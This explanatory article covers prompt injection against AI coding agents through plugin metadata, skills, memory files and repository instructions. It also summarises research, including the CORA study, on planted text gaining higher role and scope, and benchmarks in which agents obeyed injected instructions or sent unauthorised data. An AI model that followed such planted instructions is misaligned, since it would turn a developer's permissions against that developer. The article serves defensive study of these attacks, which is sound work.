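# Prompt injection through plugin metadata and retrieved context in AI coding assistants

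## How coding assistants read instructions and hold permissions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the model will read. If the model follows it, the attacker can steer the software without breaking into anything. This can happen because the model receives the user's request, the software maker's rules and the contents of any web page it opens as one run of text.

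A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands for a developer. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two of the best known. These agents read a great deal of text written by strangers while holding a developer's permissions. When a chatbot follows a planted instruction, it produces a bad answer that its user can discard. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent may act on the instruction by installing packages, changing authentication files or sending data over the network.

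### The agent cycle

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and enforces permissions. The input for any one step is the context, meaning all the text the model receives for that step, whatever its source. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex works through a request, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

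1. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a file or query some service.
3. The harness checks the tool call against the permission settings. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the developer.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and returns to the first step.

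One request from the developer can set off hundreds of tool calls. The harness resends the whole history each time, with the newest result at the end, so a paragraph the agent read at step 3 is still in the input at step 40. The harness replaces the history with a shorter version derived from the same text only when the context nears its size limit.

Each message in the context carries a role, a label for how much authority the model should give its text. OpenAI's roles, from most to least authority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic's interface has a system field, user and assistant messages, and separate blocks for tool results. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic publishes no explicit ranking like OpenAI's, but its documentation gives system instructions precedence over conflicting user instructions and advises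 builders to keep untrusted content inside tool results. The providers train their models to respect these ranks.

OpenAI's "developer" role belongs to whoever builds or configures the application. A software developer using the assistant types in the "user" role, which ranks one level lower. The harness assigns these roles, so a role records where the harness placed a piece of text, which may have little to do with who wrote it.

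### What a plugin adds

A coding agent comes with tools for files, searches and shell commands, and developers extend it with plugins. Anthropic defines a plugin as a directory of components that Claude Code installs and loads as one unit. It usually includes a manifest file that gives the plugin's name, version and description. Most plugins come from a marketplace, a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. A plugin may contain skills, subagents, hooks and servers for outside tools. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* also lists more technical parts, such as background monitors.

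A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of job. Harnesses load skills in two stages. In Claude Code the model sees a short description of every available skill when the session starts, and the full text enters the context only when someone or something calls for the skill, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains. The model usually makes that choice itself, and it has only the description to go on. So the publisher of a skill gets a line or two into every session, relevant or not, and those same lines govern whether the rest follows. (A developer can switch this off for a given skill and call it by hand.)

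Outside tools mostly connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external programs and data. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists three things an MCP server can offer: resources (data to read), prompts (reusable instruction templates) and tools (functions the agent can run). Each tool's metadata includes its name, a description and definitions of its parameters. Bolin's example is a weather tool with a one-line description and two parameters, latitude and longitude. The model reads this metadata to decide when and how to call the tool. The format does not stop a publisher from putting a command to the model in the metadata, which looks like documentation to a programmer.

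Harness makers have begun to load tool metadata later. Claude Code now puts only tool names and the server's general instructions into the context until the model needs a specific tool. AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 conference talk describes a similar policy for Codex. The stated reasons are speed, cost and space in the context. Loading later also reduces some of the exposure to prompt injection, though the server's general instructions still load at the start. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a session, so the metadata in use a month after installation may differ from what the developer saw when installing it.

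A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically when a given event occurs, such as a code formatter that runs after every edit. The model does not choose to run the hook, but the hook's output can still enter the context.

Coding assistants also read standing instructions from files. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, and Codex looks for one called AGENTS.md, which Claude Code can read as a substitute. Teams use these files to record build commands and coding conventions, and commonly keep them in the repository so that everyone who clones the project gets the same ones. Claude Code also supports rules files that load only when the agent opens a matching part of the project. The agent writes notes for itself in memory files and reads them back in later sessions. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, whichever limit comes first.

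### One request, text by text

Suppose a developer has cloned an open-source repository and one of its tests fails. The developer has installed a documentation plugin, which contains an MCP server with a search tool and a skill that explains how to look up a software library. The developer types "fix the failing test".

The table lists the texts that enter the context during this job. The roles come from Bolin's account and from Li and colleagues, who read the source code of Codex (version 0.120.0) and Claude Code (version 2.1.88) and then ran the agents to confirm where each text ended up.

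| Text | Who wrote it | Role in Codex | Role in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core instructions | OpenAI or Anthropic | System message and a separate instructions field | System |
| Metadata of the plugin's search tool | The plugin's publisher | None: a separate list of tools, placed ahead of the conversation | Name at the start, the rest on demand |
| Description of the plugin's skill | The plugin's publisher | Developer | User |
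| AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the repository | The repository's maintainers | User | User |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The agent | Developer | User |
| Working directory, shell and similar facts | The harness, from the developer's machine | User | System |
| Recent commit messages | Anyone whose commits the project accepted | Tool, if the agent looks them up | System |
| "Fix the failing test" | The developer | User | User |
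| Test output and source files | The repository's contributors | Tool | Tool result |
| Documentation that the search tool returns | The author of the documentation | Tool | Tool result |

(On the row for the working directory the two sources disagree. Bolin gives the user role; Li and colleagues put the same block one rank higher. Codex may have changed between January and the version they tested.)

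The developer wrote one of the ten rows. The ranks also don't follow any sensible order of trust. In Codex, a skill description by an unknown publisher ranks above the developer's own request. In Claude Code, the text of recent commits sits at system level, and Anthropic's *Explore the context window* confirms that branch, status and commit information loads at the end of the system prompt. This doesn't prove that a model would obey a commit message over its user, which would have to be tested by experiment. But the labels are meant to help the model decide what to follow, and in these cases they rank less trusted text above the user's request.

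After receiving the request, the model issues a command to run the test suite. The harness permits it and adds the output to the context. That output includes error messages worded by whoever wrote the tests and the libraries they use. The model then opens the test file and the code it tests. If the failure involves an unfamiliar library function and the description of the plugin's skill fits, the agent loads the full skill and calls the search tool, which returns a page of documentation. The model edits a source file, runs the tests again and reports success.

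Even a developer who watches the whole session carefully would see only a fraction of what the model reads. In Anthropic's walkthrough of a comparable bug fix, which uses representative numbers, the context holds about 7,850 tokens (the word fragments in which model input is measured) before the developer types anything, and the request adds 45. The main source file adds 2,400 more, but the terminal shows only a single line with the file's name. The test output is 1,200 tokens long, and the developer sees only a count of passed tests.

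### Who decides whether an action runs

Permission settings control whether the model's tool calls take effect. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal, including version control, package managers and system utilities. If the developer's login can push code to the company's servers or read a cloud key from a file, the agent's commands can do so too, unless a setting prevents it.

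The oldest control is the approval prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness requires approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. One of the other modes allows file edits and a few common file commands without a prompt, and another bypasses nearly all prompts. To avoid approving the same action repeatedly, a developer can also save an allow rule, for example for the command that runs the tests, which then runs without a prompt.

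A sandbox, by contrast, puts technical limits on what a process can access, such as which folders it may write to and whether it may use the network, without needing anyone's approval. It can cover less than developers assume. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and must supply their own safeguards. In the failing-test example, the sandbox therefore confines the test run but not the documentation plugin's server.

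The newest control is automatic review, in which a second model inspects actions in place of the developer and blocks those it classes as risky. Anthropic calls this auto mode and has made it the default for interactive terminal sessions. By default, the reviewing model trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remotes, which are the servers the project already pushes its code to. Saved allow rules still apply before the reviewer sees an action. However, Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, says that the harness sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

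One reason to replace human approval is that users seem to get into the habit of saying yes. Anthropic reports that they accept 93% of approval prompts. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so even attentive users would probably accept most of them, and the figure does not show how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic also reports that auto mode matched or outperformed human approval in its internal attack exercises, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the comparison is with users who approve almost everything.

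Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad change. Snapshots cannot reverse actions on remote systems or take back a password that has already left the machine.

Running the test suite in the example executes code that the repository's contributors wrote, and the risk is the same when a developer runs the tests by hand. Prompt injection adds another risk, because text that nobody meant to execute, such as a comment, an error message or a page of documentation, can also lead the assistant to run commands.

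### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is a little older than today's coding agents. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu, of the security company Preamble, reported it to OpenAI as "command injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" that September. The early cases were all direct prompt injection, in which the person who types the input is the attacker and the company that built the application is the target. For example, a company gave a model fixed instructions to translate whatever the user typed into French, and a user typed a sentence telling the model to disregard the translation and write something else, which it often did.

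Kai Greshake and colleagues described the other form, indirect prompt injection, in 2023. The attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. That user is the victim and may never see the planted text. Greshake's group demonstrated the attack against several systems of the day, few of which could do much beyond searching and writing.

Indirect prompt injection is the form that matters for coding agents, since developers have little reason to attack their own machines. Liu and colleagues trace the weakness to the way trusted instructions and untrusted content enter the model as a single stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between them. Database programmers dealt with a similar fault, in which user input could turn into database commands, by sending commands and data through separate channels. A language model has no such internal separation.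 Roles are an attempt to create one through training, but a trained preference is weaker than a boundary that software enforces.

Liu and colleagues observe that planted text works even when it is worded neutrally, as a routine step the project requires before other work begins. An AGENTS.md file is full of such sentences, and the agent is supposed to follow them.

### The confused deputy and three kinds of escalation

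In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a directory that also contained the system's billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file, so the compiler destroyed the records. Nobody had stolen a password, and every individual permission was in order, but the compiler had used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it.

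A coding agent under indirect injection is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the developer's authority for good reasons, but a stranger decides how that authority is used. The agent can be misled by any sentence it reads, not just by a file name as the compiler could, and it will work out the details of the stranger's task on its own.

Writers on the subject often call the result "privilege escalation". The classic meaning is that a program or person gains new rights on a computer, as when an ordinary account becomes an administrator. With coding agents, the phrase covers three kinds of gains in authority.

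An attacker may gain authority over the model's instructions when text from a tool result, which has the lowest rank, ends up in a file that the harness loads at a higher rank. The higher rank gives the model a formal reason to defer to that text. Li and colleagues call this message-role context privilege escalation and formally define both it and its counterpart across sessions.

A tool result normally disappears when the session ends. But if the agent copies a planted instruction from it into a memory file, the instruction gains authority over later sessions. If that file belongs to the user's account rather than to one project, the instruction also carries over into the developer's unrelated work.

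Of the things an attacker can gain, authority over the developer's machine and accounts has the most direct consequences. Liu and colleagues describe the assistant as the attacker's shell because it runs the attacker's commands with the developer's privileges.

These gains can occur separately. A planted sentence may get a single harmful command to run and leave no trace in later context, or it may stay in a memory file for weeks and at most cause bad code reviews.

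In many attacks of this last, most damaging kind, the agent gains no new rights from the operating system. The developer's account could already read the key file and reach the network, and the developer had already given the agent that access. The attacker gains control over how the agent uses it. Some attacks also change the harness's settings so that the agent no longer has to ask before acting, but the commands still run under the developer's ordinary account. Conventional defences are awkward to apply because an operating system that checks whether the user may read the file will correctly allow it.

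### Two attackers

Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who control content that the agent processes, such as a web page, an issue report or a pull request, from attackers who publish a component that the developer installs, such as a skill, a plugin or an MCP server. Maloyan and Namiot make nearly the same distinction between a "content injector" and a "tool publisher", and they assume the publisher can also do everything the injector can. They add an attacker who can intercept network traffic, a problem that predates language models. Both papers assume that the attacker has no direct access to the victim's computer.

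In the failing-test example, the content attacker might be someone who wrote a documentation page or a bug report. This attacker doesn't need anyone to install anything, but has to wait for the agent to read the text. The text usually arrives in the lowest role, but a harness that copies commit messages into the system-level text gives them a higher one. Maloyan and Namiot assume that an attacker cannot directly modify the agent's system prompt, and this copying makes that assumption less reliable.

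The publisher of the documentation plugin has to persuade the developer to install it, but is in a much better position once it is installed. The skill description is in the context before the developer types anything, and Codex ranks it above the developer's own messages. The MCP server runs outside the Codex sandbox. If the plugin contains a hook, the publisher may not need prompt injection, because the harness runs the hook's command whether or not the model would have run it.

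The maintainers of the cloned repository fit neither description neatly. Their source files are content that the agent reads as it works, but their AGENTS.md is closer to a component, because the harness loads it automatically as standing instructions. Yet the developer only had to clone the repository and start the agent in that folder, without a separate installation step.

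## Why verifying a file does not verify its instructions

Software distributors can reliably check that a file is genuine. A developer who installs a plugin for a coding agent also needs to know whether the agent should follow the instructions in it, which those checks cannot determine.

### What a hash or a signature establishes

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, so a developer who recorded the hash of a skill last month can tell whether today's copy is the same. Some installers let users pin a plugin to a specific hash or version, which prevents silent replacement as long as the harness enforces the pin. A digital signature also links the file to a publisher, who signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes.

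Hash and signature checks help against someone who tampers with a download or impersonates a publisher, but neither involves reading the file for its meaning. If the publisher wrote a harmful instruction, the hash will match and the signature will be valid. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) writes that a signature shows that someone endorsed the skill at some point, but not whether the skill behaves as its manifest claims. Under his proposed loading procedure, a skill can pass every check on its signature and signer and still load at the lowest trust level, "unverified", because nobody has yet examined what it does.

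Ordinary software has this gap too, but skills widen it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), no mechanism checks that a skill's instructions match its description, although the model relies on the description to decide whether to load them. The same file, with the same hash, can also have different permissions depending on where it runs. If a skill lists the tools it is allowed to use, Claude Code applies that list, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores it and grants whatever the host application allows.

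A hash also covers only what is in the file. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that a plugin can point to an MCP server, whose operator can change what it returns without a commit or a review. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes another problem, in which skills pass inspection individually but are insecure together. For example, one skill might have a good reason to read a configuration file that contains keys, and another might have a good reason to post summaries to a public channel, but together they could expose the keys.

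### Semantic integrity

A skill, plugin or project file has semantic integrity if its instructions direct the agent to do only what the agent's user has authorized. This does not seem to be an established meaning of the term, which database designers use for the rules that keep stored values meaningful. Authorization has to include things the user never spelled out. A developer who asks the agent to fix a failing test has authorized it to run the test suite, but probably not to email the results to anyone.

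*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the named properties closest to this distinction between verifying a file and verifying its instructions. "Tool Integrity" requires every skill, plugin or script to stay within its declared interface and documented behaviour. "Instruction Integrity" requires every agent action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Instructions in outside material count if the user has told the agent to follow them.

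Neither Tool Integrity nor Instruction Integrity is quite the same as semantic integrity. Tool Integrity measures a component against what its publisher declared. A skill that copies every file to the publisher's server would meet that standard if its documentation said so, even if the developer never read the documentation and would have objected. Instruction Integrity is a property of the agent's actions, so an agent could satisfy it by ignoring a bad line in a skill, even though the line would still be there for the next agent.

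Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into something a machine can run. Researchers have proved that one C compiler, CompCert, preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, but the proof relied on a precise definition of what a C program means. Nobody has such a definition for "fix the failing test", so there is nothing equally firm to check a skill's instructions against.

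### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Applications use a language called SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor enters text containing SQL into a website that pastes the text into a database command. The database runs the whole command because nothing in it marks which parts the programmer wrote.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a marked gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling the gap, so it treats the visitor's text only as a value. If a visitor types an SQL command into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

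In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting a fix like the one for SQL injection. He argues that a database processes commands and data separately, so a defence can enforce that separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, tries to impose a distinction that the model doesn't have internally. He is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase in endless ways.

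David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The compiler in Hardy's story could have checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file, but David C thinks designers can only reduce and contain the equivalent flaw in a language model. He says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. His argument is based on how current models work, so it does not prove that every future design will share the weakness.

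The SQL fix also depends on the data being inert, as a customer's name never needs to alter the query. A coding agent, however, is useful because what it reads changes what it does next. It uses an error message to decide which file to open, and documentation to decide which function to call. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether this factual claim is true, and if it disregards all such claims, it will also disregard genuine approvals. A perfect separation between instructions and data would therefore make the agent less useful, even if someone could build it.

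### When the whole file is instructions

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) argues that skills are even harder to defend. Most defences against indirect prompt injection look for instructions in a place that should hold only data, or train the model to ignore them there. But a skill consists entirely of instructions, and users install it so that the model will follow them, so a rule against obeying instructions found in data doesn't help. A defence would have to identify which instructions are harmful, and those have the same form as the legitimate ones.

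One example is a skill for making presentations. Alongside sensible design advice, it includes an instruction to back up each edited document to a central server. The instruction is written in the same imperative style as the advice around it. It could be a legitimate backup step or a way to steal every document the agent edits, depending on who runs the server.

A harness could give skill text the same low priority as a web page, but an agent that treated the text as information rather than instructions would be much worse at using the skill. Other defences use the user's request to determine which steps the agent may take, before it reads anything else. Schmotz and colleagues point out that this also works poorly for skills, because a skill exists to supply steps that the user did not know or did not want to type. The same is true of an AGENTS.md file.

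The argument applies more strongly to some attacks than to others. The paper's benchmark separates 30 "obvious" injections, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals, from 41 "contextual" ones like the backup line. No project would want the obvious ones, so an agent or a scanner could in principle reject them from the text alone, though agents in these tests often didn't. The contextual ones are harder to reject because the same text could be a legitimate instruction or an attack.

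### The same upload in two projects

Contextual integrity helps describe what is missing from the text. Helen Nissenbaum developed it in 2004 as a theory of privacy, and Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum put parts of it into formal logic in 2006. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of its setting. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist, but passing the same results to the patient's employer would be a violation.

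The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (whose information it is), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the flow is allowed). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosing information to actions in general. The sender becomes whoever originated the request, and the transmission principle becomes the authority the user has delegated.

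Suppose a consultancy publishes a skill for running software tests that includes an instruction to upload the test logs to the consultancy's server after each run. One company has hired the consultancy to maintain its tests. At another company, a developer found the skill in a marketplace and installed it because it had a good description.

| Parameter | Company that hired the consultancy | Company that found the skill in a marketplace |
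|---|---|---|
| Sender of the request | The consultancy | The consultancy |
| Receiver | The consultancy's server | The consultancy's server |
| Type of information | Test logs | Test logs |
| Subject | The company, which agreed to share its logs | Customers whose records appear in the logs |
| Transmission principle | A contract, and the developer's consent | None |

The instruction, the command and the destination are the same in both columns. The upload is part of the service at the first company, but at the second it takes customers' records without permission, which is theft if the consultancy published the skill for that purpose. Inspecting the skill file can reveal the sender, the receiver and the type of information, and a valid signature makes the sender more certain. The other two rows depend on facts about the company that inspecting the file cannot reveal.

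In their benchmark, Schmotz and colleagues pair each contextual injection with two policies, one that authorises the action and one that forbids it. The agent should follow the instruction under the first policy and refuse it under the second, even though the skill's text is the same.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use the same observation to argue that checking has limits. Two situations can look identical to the agent even after it has checked everything it can. In one, the action is proper, and in the other, an attacker has arranged the same appearances. Since the agent sees the same thing both times, it must act with the same probability, *p*. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so an agent that stops 90% of these attacks will also refuse 90% of the matching legitimate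 requests.

The mathematics is simple, but the conclusion depends on indistinguishable pairs existing, and the paper acknowledges that the theorem does not show they always will. That depends on what the agent can verify. In the consultancy case, the agent could ask the developer or look for a company policy stored where an attacker can't write. Either would let it tell the two situations apart. The paper predicts that unverifiable cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

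### Screening ten thousand skills

Marketplaces and companies can scan skills to help decide which ones to allow. But when malicious skills are rare, even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms.

A hypothetical marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. A scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
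|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 16%. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless skills can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Catching every malicious skill would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 17%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner would have to cut its false alarms to just under 1% of harmless skills.

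Scanning still lowers the risk. A skill taken at random from the marketplace has a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious, compared with about 1 in 1,900 for a cleared one. But someone has to review the 590 flagged skills, and a reviewer who has just dismissed five false alarms in a row may not check the next one carefully. The five malicious skills that the scanner missed are now labeled clean. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't adapt, but in practice a publisher can edit a rejected skill and resubmit it.

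A deeper problem is that the table puts every skill in one of two rows, and the consultancy's skill belongs in both. If the marketplace flags it, the company with the contract gets a false alarm, and if the marketplace clears it, the second company loses its customers' data. A better scanner would not fix this, because the marketplace labels the file, and the correct label varies from one installation to another.

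### Would better models settle it?

People routinely judge context without a formal boundary between instructions and data. For example, an employee who receives a strange request usually knows when to check with someone. A good enough model might do the same.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found some evidence for this using 300 scenarios in email, coding, project management and finance. In each scenario, a user delegates a limited kind of task and a later request goes beyond it. With no earlier requests, three leading models carried out the excessive request in 30% to 36% of cases. After a history of legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 in about 24%. In a separate test, a message mixed a permitted request with a forbidden one. GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden part 65% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5.4, did so 34% of the time. When the user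 stated the limit explicitly, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped violating it. Newer models may do better still.

Much of that improvement came from giving the models more information about what the user wanted, but an attacker can supply false information. In the same paper, an automated attacker that revised its emails after failures got an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send unauthorised messages in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the unrevised emails. The revised emails made false claims of authority that the assistant had no way to check, so they could succeed without exploiting a weakness in its reasoning.

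So the reply refutes one step in the argument. A model without a built-in boundary won't necessarily judge badly, and one that judges well would also be a better scanner. But the premises still hold. A hash doesn't show what a file means, the model receives everything as one stream, and, most importantly, whether an upload is proper depends on facts outside the file. A more capable model may be better at noticing that it lacks such a fact and looking for it, but it can't deduce from a skill whether the company has a contract with the publisher.

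### Would limits on authority be enough?

The other reply is that nobody needs to verify what the instructions mean if the agent can't do much harm by following them. David C favours this approach and recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. He quotes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

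*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies similar thinking to coding agents. Its design treats the user's request, the configured system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and repository files, command output and the project's own configuration files as untrusted. Because the model has read both kinds of text, the harness treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation, where even persuasive text in a skill cannot change them.

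Metere proposes a gate of the same general kind for skills. Each skill's manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading under one folder or contacting one host, and the gate blocks anything else. If nobody has verified the skill, a person must also approve every action that the harness cannot undo. Verification reduces the number of approvals, so people are less tempted to approve everything. But at Metere's "declared" level, verification rests on the professional reputation of whoever examined the skill, and he describes his top level, a machine-checked proof, as aspirational.

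According to this reply, the argument's premises are all true, but its conclusion that safety requires semantic integrity is wrong. This is correct for many attacks. For example, a presentation skill with no network access can't upload anything, even if its text contains instructions to do so, and a harness can enforce that restriction without interpreting the text.

Restricting privileges works less well where the legitimate job needs the same authority as the attack. The test-running skill has to read logs and, at the first company, contact the consultancy's server. Permission to contact that server does not specify which logs may be sent there. Information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, can help, but someone who knows about the contract still has to write the restriction. The advantage is that this person can decide once, in advance, without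 an attacker's text in front of them. A rule that drops privileges when an agent reads untrusted text is also hard to apply to a coding agent, which reads strangers' text almost continuously. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the developer's permissions as soon as the agent opened a file that someone else wrote.

An agent can cause harm without taking a forbidden action. Qu and colleagues call the missing protection "Judgment Integrity", which means that adding text with no bearing on the right answer should not change the agent's decision. They find that CaMeL, a defence that fully enforces their rules on instructions and data flow, does not address this. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review a code change, and a comment in the code states that the security team has already examined it. The agent might believe the comment and approve a flawed change, using only the permissions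 it needs to write a review.

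## Source-code studies of how untrusted text gains authority

Planted text gains authority when the harness has a route from a place of low authority to one of higher authority, and the model copies or obeys the text. Whether the model does so depends on its training and partly on chance. The route is ordinary code, so researchers can look for it by reading the harness's source and recording what the harness sends to the model.

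### Content, role and scope

Li and colleagues did this for 12 harnesses in a study published in September 2026. They use the term "context source" for any place from which a harness takes text, such as a memory file, a skill description, a directory listing or the result of a web search. They describe each source by three properties:

*S* = (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*)

The content *s* is the text itself. The role *ρ* is the rank the text receives when it enters the context. The scope *σ* is the set of sessions the text enters: one session, every session in one project, or every session the developer runs on that machine. The paper calls the widest scope "user", after the user account on the computer, but "user-wide" is clearer because "user" is easy to confuse with the user role.

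Roles follow the provider's ranking (in Codex, tool below user below developer), and scopes run from session through project to user-wide.

An escalation involves a source *S*₁ that the attacker controls and a source *S*₂ that ends up holding the same or similar text, which the paper writes as *s*₁ ≃ *s*₂. Li and colleagues define two kinds:

- In message-role context privilege escalation, the text reaches a more trusted role: *ρ*₁ < *ρ*₂.
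- In cross-scope context privilege escalation, the text reaches a wider scope: *σ*₁ < *σ*₂.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to look up how a library works, and the page it opens contains a planted sentence presented as a project convention. Codex keeps a memory summary in the developer's home directory and loads it as a developer message.

| What happens | Content | Role | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
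| The agent opens the page | Page text with the planted sentence | Tool | Session |
| The agent records the "convention" in its memory summary | A note repeating the sentence | None until the file loads | None until the file loads |
| The developer starts Codex in an unrelated project a week later | The same note | Developer | User-wide |

In the notation, (page text, tool, session) has become (note, developer, user-wide). Both kinds of escalation have occurred, since tool < developer and session < user-wide. The note outranks anything the developer types, and closing the first session or deleting the first project doesn't remove it.

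The paper doesn't specify how similar the two texts must be. Some looseness is unavoidable, because an agent normally rewords what it stores. The problem is also harder to fix because legitimate information takes the same route. If the page had correctly reported that a function was renamed, and the agent had noted it for next time, that text would have gained the same rank. A harness that closed the route would lose much of what memory is for.

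### Finding the sources and testing them

Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA (Context Risk Analyzer) to search for such routes. A language-model agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, first reads the harness's source code to work out where the program starts, where setup ends and how the harness builds its requests to the model. It then lists every context source with a claimed role and scope. A file that the harness looks for in two places with different scopes counts as two sources.

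Language models make mistakes in this kind of work, so CORA checks the claims by modifying the harness to log every request to the model and running it in an isolated container. It then puts a random string, called a canary, into the source being tested. If the canary appears in a logged request, text from that source reaches the model, and the field containing the canary shows which role the text is given.

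To find the scope, CORA starts the harness twice in one project and once in a different folder. If the canary appears all three times, the scope is user-wide. If it appears only in the two project runs, the scope is the project, and if it appears only in the first run, the scope is the session. The agent that prepares the test is never given the canary, and ordinary code does the matching, so the model can't produce a positive result just by claiming one.

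CORA then pairs each confirmed source with those that have a higher role or a wider scope. For each pair, it plants a harmless instruction in the lower source, such as to include a certain phrase in the reply. It runs the agent and checks whether the agent has copied the instruction into the higher source. It then deletes the original instruction and starts a new session with an unrelated request, such as summarising the repository. If the agent still obeys the instruction, the stored copy must be responsible.

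The team spent 40 hours compiling a list of sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand and checked CORA against it. CORA found 28 of 30 sources in Codex and 38 of 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false report. Nobody has checked its accuracy on other harnesses.

### What the 282 sources are

Across the 12 harnesses, CORA listed 463 candidate sources and confirmed 282 of them, between 15 and 41 per harness. It dropped 161 that it classified as sources where nobody could place free text, and it could not build a working test for the other 20.

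| Type of source | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| Configuration files | 97 |
| Skills, MCP servers, subagents and other third-party components | 79 |
| Memory and instruction files | 68 |
| Facts about the environment, such as file names and commit messages | 38 |

The canary test showed that text placed in each of the 282 sources reaches the model in a known role and scope. Li and colleagues call all of these sources vulnerable, but the test did not show that an outsider can write to each one. An outsider usually can't edit a configuration file in the developer's home directory, for instance, except by getting the agent to do it.

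Of the 282 sources, 183 enter the context at the system rank, where harnesses are supposed to put their own rules. This count seems to include OpenAI's developer role, since the paper numbers the ranks in two ways. That may also explain why the paper appeared to disagree with Bolin about the role of Codex's working-directory facts. The same file can also have different ranks in different products. A project's AGENTS.md or similar file enters as a user message in Codex and Claude Code but at the system rank in Cline, Kimi CLI, Qwen Code and several others. A maintainer who writes such a file cannot know how much weight it will carry on a contributor's machine.

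The pairing step produced 1,761 candidate routes. Of these, 940 raise the role, 640 widen the scope and 181 do both. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the planted text reached the higher source and loaded from there on 1,315 routes, about three-quarters of the total. The agent then obeyed it on 1,034 routes, or 59% of the total. Results with GPT-5.4 mini were nearly the same. Most failures to load had ordinary causes, such as a source that can hold a short random string but not a sentence, or one that loads only if the developer has turned on a particular feature.

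The 59% is not an attack success rate, because each test assumes that the attacker already controls the lower source, which is easy for a web page but hard for a settings file. The test instruction was also harmless, and a model that prints a phrase on request may still refuse to upload a key. But CORA used simple, templated wording, and Li and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to do better, so they treat the number of working routes as a minimum.

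Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed helps separate their effects. On Claude Code's 51 routes, the agent obeyed the stored text on 49 with GPT-5.4 mini, 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 with Claude Opus 4.6. A more resistant model reduces the damage, but a better-worded instruction could still use the same route.

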